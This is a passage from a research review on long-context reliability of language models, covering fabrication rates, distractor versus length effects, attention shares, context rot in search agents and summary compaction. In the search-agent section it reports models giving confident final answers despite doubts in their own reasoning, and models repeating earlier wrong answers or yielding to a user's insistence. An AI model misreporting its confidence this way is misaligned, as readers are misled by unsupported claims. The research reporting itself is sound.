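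How well a model finds facts in a document does not predict how often it invents an answer when the document has none. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same on single-document questions (91.47% and 90.18% at their best temperatures), but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%. A test of fact-finding alone would not show this difference. The median model's lowest fabrication rate was about 25%, but that rate covers only questions chosen because they have no answer. Most questions in ordinary use do have an answer, so invented answers of this kind would be a smaller share of the total.

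Roig also found that on long inputs, some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit, without giving an answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14.05% of its responses to 128,000-token inputs at temperature 0, but in only 2.05% at temperature 1. Developers often set the temperature to 0 for factual work, but on long documents the harm from this setting can outweigh the benefit.

The software that runs a model can also distort the results. At 32,000 tokens and temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.38% on one group of servers and 6.35% on another. Roig suspects that different software versions caused the gap. A collapse in one model at one length, such as GLM 4.6's, needs to be reproduced before anyone treats it as a property of the model. The general pattern across 26 models is much more reliable, but it comes from a single test whose documents are all in English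 and generated from templates.

### Two hundred turns without a lost fact

In contrast to these declines, a test from December 2025 found no forgetting. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's codename, at the start of a conversation. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. At each turn, the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 facts and rules.

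GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and the DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200. When the user proposed changing the codename, GPT-4o replied that the original instruction gave a different one and asked for clarification.

The task could explain why this result differs so much from the others. The models were told at the start which 12 facts mattered, and these stayed the same at every turn. GPT-4o often restated them word for word, which put a fresh copy near the end of the context each time. By turn 100 it could copy from its previous summary without finding the original message. In the tenant example, this would be like writing "Remember that the notice period is six months" and asking the model to repeat it after every letter in the file. In the question about tomato saplings, the model wasn't told that the dates mattered,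 and had to find both and subtract one from the other. Ma and Liu describe their task as mostly retrieval, with very little reasoning.

Their design also limits how much the perfect scores can show. Each summary can copy the one before, so 200 correct turns are much weaker evidence than 200 separate conversations. The length of the input is also uncertain. Ma and Liu allowed for about 500 tokens a turn, or 100,000 in all, but at a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, the user's messages alone would total 104,000 to 208,000 tokens. They assumed that DeepSeek's window was large enough, but if the first message had dropped out of it, the model's own summaries would still have preserved the facts and the score would have been the same.

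Ma and Liu show that a model can retain facts through a long conversation when it has reason to keep repeating them. This is consistent with Chroma's finding that models do better when the question's wording leads directly to the answer. Neither result suggests that a model will find an unmarked clause when first asked about it after 100,000 tokens.

### The frontier models of autumn 2026

The best models have become much better at finding text since these studies. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives results on a test called MRCR. In the version OpenAI used, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes eight very similar requests, and must return the reply to a particular one. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea at eight different points, and the model would have to reproduce the third poem. This is harder than finding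 a single hidden fact, because the other seven poems act as distractors.

Agentpedia, a website that summarizes model releases, reports GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. GraphWalks is another long-input test, in which the model receives a list of links between randomly named points. In the variant shown below, the model must follow the links outwards from one point and list the points it reaches. The score is F1, which is lower when the list omits correct points or includes wrong ones.

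| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, tracing links | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, tracing links | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

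GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, lost nearly 18 points between the two ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than 4. The software developer Simon Willison said OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing challenge in the field. The earlier declines have almost disappeared for retrieving a passage known to be in the input, even at lengths several times greater than those Roig tested.

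Mythos 5 still lost about 12 points on GraphWalks. But Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, so the task becomes harder as well as longer. On a simpler variant, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. This suggests that tracing many steps is harder than reading a long list. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens, but window size shows only how much text a model accepts, as was clear with GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens.

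Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks measures whether answers are supported. As in the hidden-fact test, the input always contains the answer, so the scores would not show whether a model tends to invent one when it is missing. OpenAI also reports that errors on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but it lists this result among its alignment tests and does not describe it as a test of answers from documents or relate it to input length. Roig tested no proprietary models, so those fabrication rates can't be assumed to apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These models may invent far less than the open models of 2025, but a near-perfect retrieval score is not evidence that they do, given how differently GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B behaved when the answer was missing.

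## Is length itself the cause, or what the added text contains?

If the model's answers get worse when the tenant adds ten years of correspondence to the lease, the cause could be the extra length or distractors, such as letters that mention other notice periods. Chroma found that distractors lower accuracy, but its tests did not establish whether length alone also lowers it.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) argues that length itself is a cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that when the task is only to find a fact, extra length does almost no harm, and the damage comes from statements that compete with the evidence. The tenant should cut the file down if Du and colleagues are right, but if Liu is right, the tenant can keep most of the letters and deal with the few that contradict the lease.

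### Hiding the added text

Du and colleagues took short problems that models usually handle well and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of other text between each problem's evidence and its question. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three of the tasks came from standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (programming). In the fourth, VarSum, the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

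In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both in their short form and with 30,000 tokens of essays inserted. Its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, so being able to find the text did not prevent the drop. Recitation was less reliable in other cases, such as Mistral on MMLU, where the rate of successful recitation fell by 28.9 points at the same length. The "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title therefore does not describe every result.

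The researchers then made the added text less and less distracting. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later masked the added tokens so that the model could not attend to them at all. The masked tokens kept their positions, so the question still came 30,000 places after the evidence. In another test, they put the blank spaces before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question.

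| Model and task | Essays | Blank spaces | Masked tokens | Blank spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
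| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost with 30,000 added tokens. Every combination lost accuracy, and even with masking the smallest loss was 7.9 points. A masked model attends only to the words in the short problem, so the added text cannot have distracted it. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced several losses, notably Llama's on VarSum, but did not remove them. Distance from the evidence therefore seems to explain only part of the loss.

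Larger proprietary models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The results for Claude are harder to trust. Its figures for VarSum and HumanEval are identical at every length, which may be a copying error. Its MMLU accuracy also falls to 14.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

### How a model divides its attention

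Liu's account depends on how attention works. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Tokens with larger shares contribute more to what the model writes next. If the evidence has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence gets the share

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

where the sum covers all the other tokens. The exponential makes differences in score very important. Suppose clause 31.2 has a score of 5, routine letters consist of tokens with a score of −3, and each statement of a different notice period has a score of 4.5. These scores are invented, and each statement counts as one token for simplicity.

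| Other text in the window | Calculation | Share left for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 148.4 / (148.4 + 49.8) | 0.75 |
| 2,000 neutral tokens | 148.4 / (148.4 + 99.6) | 0.60 |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and three rival statements | 148.4 / (148.4 + 49.8 + 270.1) | 0.32 |

Here a *rival statement* is a distractor that gives a different answer to the question asked. Each one takes as much attention as about 1,800 neutral tokens, so adding three harms answers more than doubling the context length does.

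Neutral text is not free in this example, however. With 32,000 neutral tokens, the clause would keep a share of only 0.09. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, calculated how far the evidence must outscore everything else to be sure of keeping its share. To guarantee a share of 1 − *ε* in an input of *T* tokens, the gap in scores must be at least

log((*T* − 1)(1 − *ε*) / *ε*)

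For a share of 0.75, the gap is about 8.0 with 1,000 other tokens and 12.6 with 100,000. A model can read a lot of irrelevant text without harm if it gives that text low enough scores, but otherwise length alone will eventually make the evidence's share too small.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the distractors' scores as random. The more distractors there are, the more likely at least one is to outscore the evidence. In this model, that likelihood depends on the number of distractors with a realistic chance of doing so, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

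### Changing the content at a fixed length

Liu tested five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the input's length and the position of this sentence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. This text was either neutral filler, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, or competing filler, made of sentences in the same format as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.

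With neutral filler, four of the five models kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 at up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well at up to 32,000. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens. With competing filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Because Liu chose the nouns at random, some of the competing sentences gave a second code for the river. These rival sentences caused most of the loss in accuracy. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models' accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made little difference at these lengths. Liu could not test their effect separately in longer inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

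A rival statement also makes the question ambiguous. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in Liu's inputs shows which is right, so even a perfect reader could only guess or report both. An input of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average. Liu's scoring counts a rival's code as incorrect even though the input supports it. The low accuracies therefore reflect contradictions in the input as well as any failure to use the evidence. Real documents often provide a way to choose between conflicting statements, as when a lease overrides an agent's summary of it.

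Ghaffari and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, only one of which answered the question. When the other records were unrelated, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly. When the others had the same format but described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Similar names did less harm than a shared format. When the other records described people with the same surname, Claude made no errors and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%. Competing records can evidently reduce larger models' accuracy even when the question has one clear answer, but these losses are far smaller than those in Liu's test.

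### Is masking a fair test of length?

Liu also repeated the masking test on the river question. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers hidden from Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points. With the same numbers left visible, it didn't fall. Visible numbers add just as much length as hidden ones and could also distract the model, so if length had caused the 46-point drop, the visible numbers should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

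Liu concludes that the masking itself caused the drop in performance. It leaves a gap of thousands of positions between one visible token and the next, and such gaps do not occur in training. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results from Du and colleagues also fit this explanation. In five of the eight combinations of model and task, masking lowered performance more than visible blank spaces did, even though it should have removed any distraction from the spaces.

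Blank spaces may also be a poor substitute for neutral text. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU and found 59.1% accuracy with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, accuracy was 57.5% for visible neutral text, 53.9% for masked text and 36.0% for blank spaces. Long runs of spaces are unusual, so a model may handle them badly for reasons that have little to do with length.

The essays are ordinary, visible prose, so neither objection applies to them. An essay about writing or start-up companies contains no competing value for a variable in VarSum, yet essays produced the largest losses in six of the eight combinations. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU, so we lack the comparison that would most directly challenge the essay results. The essays are better than the masked tokens as evidence that length can do harm on reasoning problems even when the added text contains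 no competing answers.

Retrieval and reasoning may fail for different reasons. Many open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vectors by angles that depend on its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on their distance apart as well as their content. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that changing the distance alone can reverse which of two tokens scores higher. Across 49 long-context task settings in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning tasks were relatively more exposed to such reversals. Tasks that involved picking out one of several similar items were more exposed to a different fault, in which scores barely change between neighbouring positions.

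These findings rank the tasks but do not show how many wrong answers each fault causes. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted the fastest-rotating parts of the vectors, without retraining the model, accuracy rose in nearly two thirds of the settings, by up to 25 points. They tried several adjustments on the same questions and reported the best result, so gains on new questions would probably be smaller.

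### Does lost attention explain lost accuracy?

Liu measured the share of attention, *a*, that the evidence received in eight attention heads, which are separate attention calculations inside a model. Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when it stood alone. In 126,473 trials with inputs of about 500 to 2,000 tokens, Liu compared *a* with the fall in the log-probability the model assigned to the right code. The logarithm of 1/*a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in that fall, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2% to 8%.

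In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of the right code held up until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. In the lease example, doubling the neutral text leaves the clause's share well above that level, while adding three rivals lowers it to just below.

The comparison with length is less decisive than it looks because these inputs varied only fourfold in length, while their content ranged from random words to direct contradictions. Length could not explain much over so narrow a range, even if it matters over a wider one. Rivals also both reduce the attention on the evidence and make the question ambiguous, so the two effects are hard to separate. Without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though there was little loss to explain. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, and describes the evidence as predictive, not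 causal.

Other studies have changed attention directly, with mixed results. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, changed the attention calculation in Llama-3.1-8B so that high-scoring tokens got a larger share. This should have favoured the evidence, but accuracy fell, perhaps because the model had learned to work with the original calculation. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% and found no consistent improvement. They used small models and distances of up to about 100 tokens, and such words are not evidence, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that more attention to a token makes it more useful.

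Bansal and colleagues had more success. Before the model answered, they briefly trained it on the long input itself, changing only the weights that produce the vector used to compare the current token with earlier ones. This was meant to widen the gap between the attention scores of the evidence and the distractors. It improved Qwen3-4B's average results by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. This result best supports a causal role for attention, although the training could also have helped in other ways.

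### Ordinary passages and larger models

Gao and colleagues tested both explanations with passages from Wikipedia. Each input had 128,000 tokens and included one passage with the answer. They varied the share of "hard" distractors, passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The first 10% of hard distractors usually caused a disproportionate share of the drop in performance. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, they caused 58% of the total drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in attention scores meant that a token in a hard distractor received about 340 times as much attention as a token of repetitive filler.

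Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with Liu's view. They started with 131,000 tokens, of which 20% (about 26,000) were hard distractors and most of the rest were random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose as they removed random passages, even though all the hard distractors remained. When they instead started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those, accuracy rose about as much until the input was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors raised accuracy more only at the end, when almost none were left.

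Removing random passages helped much more than it should have if competition were the only cause. So text that doesn't compete for the answer can still reduce accuracy in very long inputs, even when the task is mostly to find a fact. Random prose may be harder to ignore than the random numbers and repeated sentences in Liu's neutral filler.

Competition accounted for only part of the loss in much shorter inputs as well. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 excerpts of about 50 words each. Phi-2 produced the exact reference answer for 52.5% of the questions when given only the right excerpt, and for 24.5% when also given 19 close competitors. Replacing 15 of those competitors with less relevant excerpts of similar length raised the share only to 30.5%. The four remaining competitors could explain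 much of the remaining loss, because the first few hard distractors did so much damage in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The extra length could also explain some of it.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested larger and more recent models on BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and objects in passages from novels. Arjmandi kept all the facts and cut each input to a quarter of its length where there was enough filler to remove. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 0.196 to 0.279 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.325 to 0.429. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed, at about 0.73 and 0.94.

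Arjmandi's explanation, that the two stronger models were already near their ceiling, is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus. On one of the harder tasks, Opus scored 0.90 with no filler, 0.40 with 32,000 tokens, and 0.35 after most of the filler was removed. Each length had only 20 questions, but the pattern suggests that removing only part of the filler may not restore accuracy. All four models are older than the best of late 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval among similar requests shows that neither length nor competing text has to be as damaging as it was for Liu's small models.

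### Shortening the input or removing conflicts

Du and colleagues propose a two-step remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers in a fresh context that contains only those passages and the question. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two sets of questions from the RULER benchmark. Because the remedy removes distracting text along with the extra length, these gains do not show which of the two had lowered accuracy. The remedy also raised Mistral's score from 70.6% to 76.2% when no text had been added, so some of its benefit came from something other than removing added text.

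The two-step method works only if the model copies the right passages. Similarly, Ghaffari and colleagues say that any filter helps when the benefit of reducing competition outweighs the risk of losing the evidence. Cutting text without regard to its content is much worse. When Arjmandi cut the middle of each BABILong input, leaving a quarter of its length, fewer than 1% of the inputs kept all the facts, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.921 to 0.308.

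Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model, and considers this more important than shortening the text. For the lease, that would mean leaving in the letters about cleaning and parking but resolving the contradiction introduced by the agent's summary, which gives the wrong notice period. The two-step method would not resolve it by itself. The summary is relevant to the question, so a model that copies out everything about notice would include the wrong period in the shorter context.

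Removing a contradiction also requires knowing which statement to keep. If a later letter formally changed the notice period from six months to nine, the letter would contradict clause 31.2 and be correct. A filter that always preferred the lease would delete the correct period and leave the model with good support for the wrong one. When the dates and legal status of the documents do not show which period applies, it is better to give the tenant both periods and where each one appears.

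## What happens when a model's own searches and earlier turns fill its context?

Unlike a lease, a search agent's context keeps changing as the model works, and the model writes part of it. After 20 searches about the tenant's notice period, the context holds the question, the 20 queries, their results, and the model's reasoning after each result. Some of that reasoning may be wrong. If an early search returns the letting agent's mistaken summary, the model may write "The lease requires three months' notice" and start looking for the landlord's address. In later steps, it can treat that sentence as established. The sentence acts like a rival statement that the model wrote itself, and nothing in the context marks it as less reliable than clause 31.2.

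A mistake that the model keeps restating can last through the whole search, just as the 12 facts lasted through Ma and Liu's long conversations.

### How long searches end

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how search agents fail as their context fills. It tested four leading open-weight models of early 2026: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. It left out proprietary models because they usually conceal the reasoning the study needed to examine. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 turns to search and open pages before answering.

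The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch require searches of the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. A typical question gives several clues about an unnamed person or thing, and the agent has to find what fits them all. The researchers ran each question five times. A model judge sorted the runs by how they ended, using the final answer and the last piece of reasoning before it. The judge's labels matched human labels on 98.7% of 300 runs.

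| How the run ended | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 33.8–44.6% | 65.9–74.6% | 51.4–59.0% |
| Gave up | 5.2–38.6% | 11.4–24.4% | 0–11.6% |
| Wrong answer, with doubts in the reasoning | 19.6–48.2% | 1.8–13.7% | 5.4–22.2% |
| Wrong answer, without doubts | 8.0–11.6% | 1.7–2.9% | 23.4–27.0% |
| Reached a limit without answering | 0% | 1.6–8.0% | 0% |

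Across the four models, 45% to 58% of BrowseComp runs ended with the model giving up or offering an uncertain wrong answer. No run reached the limit on context or turns, so the models could have kept searching when they stopped. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs, but as runs grew longer, the models more often gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers.

Unlike a model that gives up, one that answers despite its doubts makes an unsupported claim. The reader may not know this, because the doubts are in the model's reasoning. In one run, the question asked who governed a certain state in 2005 and gave three clues to identify it. The model considered only US states and settled on Alaska, which fitted one clue. Its reasoning listed the two that didn't fit, but it still answered "Frank H. Murkowski". The reference answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, who governed a state in India.

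The difficulty of the questions does not seem to fully explain why long runs fail more often. Many failures on easier questions ended the same way as those on hard ones, even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four of its five runs. Xia and colleagues also had a judge mark each step at which the model was making no progress. Runs were more likely to end in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer if they had more such steps than other runs of similar length, or if they were longer than other runs with a similar share of such steps.

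The researchers conclude that a record of failed attempts makes a model more likely to stop. This is plausible, but a hard question could cause both. When they told the models to continue, up to twice per run, the rate of these failures on BrowseComp barely changed, going from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5.

### Seven ways to manage the context

If telling the model to continue doesn't help, a developer can change what it sees. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods of doing this with a plain agent that keeps everything in its context.

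Three of the methods use *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. One summarizes when the context reaches a set length (32,000 tokens for web searches and 96,000 for BrowseComp-Plus). Another summarizes after every 10 turns. The third summarizes when the judge finds no progress in half of the last 10 turns.

Three more use *trimming*, which deletes search results and opened pages without rewriting them. "Discard all" deletes every result except the latest when the context reaches the set length. "Keep latest" preserves the last three turns in full and deletes older results as the search proceeds. The third also writes a summary when the context reaches the set length.

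The seventh, FoldAgent, uses *isolation*. The main agent gives part of the task to a sub-agent, which searches in a separate context. The sub-agent returns only a short report, so its failed searches never enter the main agent's context.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen3.5 | Average accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp: tool calls | Gave up or doubted a wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
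| Plain agent | 54.4% | 51.8% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% |
| Summary at set length | 59.3% | 60.4% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Summary every 10 turns | 60.7% | 58.2% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| Summary when progress stalls | 59.3% | 60.3% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% |
| Discard all | 60.3% | 59.5% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Keep latest | 60.1% | 59.9% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Keep latest, with summary | 62.9% | 60.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
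| FoldAgent | 64.9% | 57.5% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

The first two columns show averages across the three benchmarks. Every method raised the average, by 4.9 to 10.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 5.7 to 8.6 for GLM-4.7. FoldAgent was the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent, since FoldAgent requires the model to decide when and how to delegate.

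The researchers argue that all seven methods work by prompting further exploration, because with fewer failed attempts in its context, the model keeps searching instead of stopping. Consistent with this, Qwen3.5 made about twice as many tool calls or more on BrowseComp under every method. But much of the extra searching did not produce correct answers. Summarizing at a set length cut the rate of giving up or doubting a wrong answer by 51 points, but it raised accuracy by only 11.6 points and runs without any answer by 38. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, Qwen3.5 made 57.7 calls instead of 41.7, and accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

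The methods also shorten the input, which could help by itself. To separate the two effects, someone would have to replace the failed attempts with neutral text of the same length.

Another option is *parallel sampling*, in which the plain agent attempts a question several times, each time starting with an empty history, and a rule picks one answer. Xia and colleagues ran eight attempts per question and compared majority voting with choosing the attempt that had the fewest turns or tokens. They raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points by excluding attempts in which the model gave up or expressed doubt, unless that left none. For the same number of tool calls, the best context-management method did better than parallel sampling on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but parallel sampling matched or beat it on xbench-DeepSearch.

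Confident answers are more likely to be correct on some benchmarks than on others. When Qwen3.5 expressed no doubt, its answer was right 98% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, 78% on BrowseComp and 69% on xbench-DeepSearch.

### Repeating earlier errors

A model that has written something false may also repeat it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and wrote follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Except in programming, the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, and the judging software looked up the source and checked whether it contained the claim.

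For research questions, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Across seven models, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). The rate of unsupported claims rose over the conversation in all three areas that required citations. It fell in programming, a drop the researchers attribute to later questions being narrower.

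They argue that the models build on their own mistakes. The repeated references are consistent with that, but about 80% to 96% of the incorrect references were not repeated, so repetition explains at most part of the rise. The rise may also have occurred because the follow-up questions asked for more obscure details. Even when a model does repeat a false reference, it could have produced it both times from parametric memory, without being influenced by the first.

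In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) isolated the influence of a model's earlier error. They asked four open models (30 to 120 billion parameters) questions from BrowseComp-Plus without any documents and recorded each model's wrong answers. Then they gave the model two versions of a conversation with the same passages, which contained the right answer. One version also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated confidently.

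The earlier wrong answer lowered Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy by 16.1 points, from 73.2% to about 57%. The other three models lost 2 points or less. When the user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed. So most of these models can correct their own mistake when the evidence is in their context and the user doesn't defend the mistake.

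Models do much worse when the evidence is missing. Pagadala and colleagues also supplied passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. Gemma-4-31B rightly declined to answer 383 questions from these passages, but it repeated its earlier wrong answer on 160 of them when that answer was in the conversation. In the tenant's case, a model that would have replied "These pages do not give a notice period" might instead reply "three months" because it had written that before.

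The researchers then let two of the models search for themselves. A tentative wrong answer at the start raised the share of runs that ended with that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. It didn't consistently lower accuracy, because both models were usually wrong anyway. Further searching didn't always help. In 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passages in its context from the start, but in 19 of them it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer.

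Early errors also matter in longer research tasks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced later errors to the unsupported claims they appeared to build on. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of those original errors occurred in the first third of the run. Some of that imbalance is expected, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

### What a summary does to support

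Compaction is now routine, and most readers of the final answer will not know that it happened. *Slipstream* (2026) cites Anthropic's advice to start it at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones, well before the window is full.

Suppose the model reads the letting agent's summary and compacts its history to "Notice period: three months". The figure remains without its source or original wording, so if a later search finds clause 31.2, the model can't tell whether the figure came from the lease, a letter or a guess. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that a summary can keep a conclusion but remove the evidence needed to revise it. Trimming carries the same risk because it deletes the pages the model read and can leave its reasoning about them.

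Several studies from 2026 measure parts of this problem, but none measures how often a search agent's final answer relies on a claim whose source passage was removed by a summary.

Losing information does not always lead to false claims. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers filled a Claude model's context with 2,000 facts about drugs, then compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. The model answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said the information was missing for the other 12. It gave no wrong answers, but 20 questions are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

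The greater danger to support is a summary that keeps a claim but changes its status, for example from an opinion to a fact. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports Kwon's count of notes that memory software wrote from conversations and emails. The notes lost a qualification or attribution that the claim needed in 55% of cases when the source was hearsay, and in 7% when it was business email. For example, "The agent thinks it is three months" becomes "It is three months". In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), repeated rewriting of memories introduced more and more errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. When the researchers gave three models a distorted memory instead of a correct one, failures on later questions rose by 84 to 93 points.

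Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 667 summaries from agents that operate simulated apps. A classifier found no source for 17.9% of the summaries' 26,881 entries in either the apps' output or the previous summary. The rate was 3.4% for exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and 67.7% for tasks still to do. These figures are upper bounds, because the classifier tended to miss real sources. They also overstate the number of false statements, since a plan can be sensible without a source.

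Even so, the unsupported entries contributed to failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any app output, and 3 contradicted the output. In one run, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

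*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse stronger models perform when they work from summaries. The researchers chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway, and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. Twelve models wrote the summaries, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are slightly older than the best models of late 2026. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Some failures may have occurred because the agent was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

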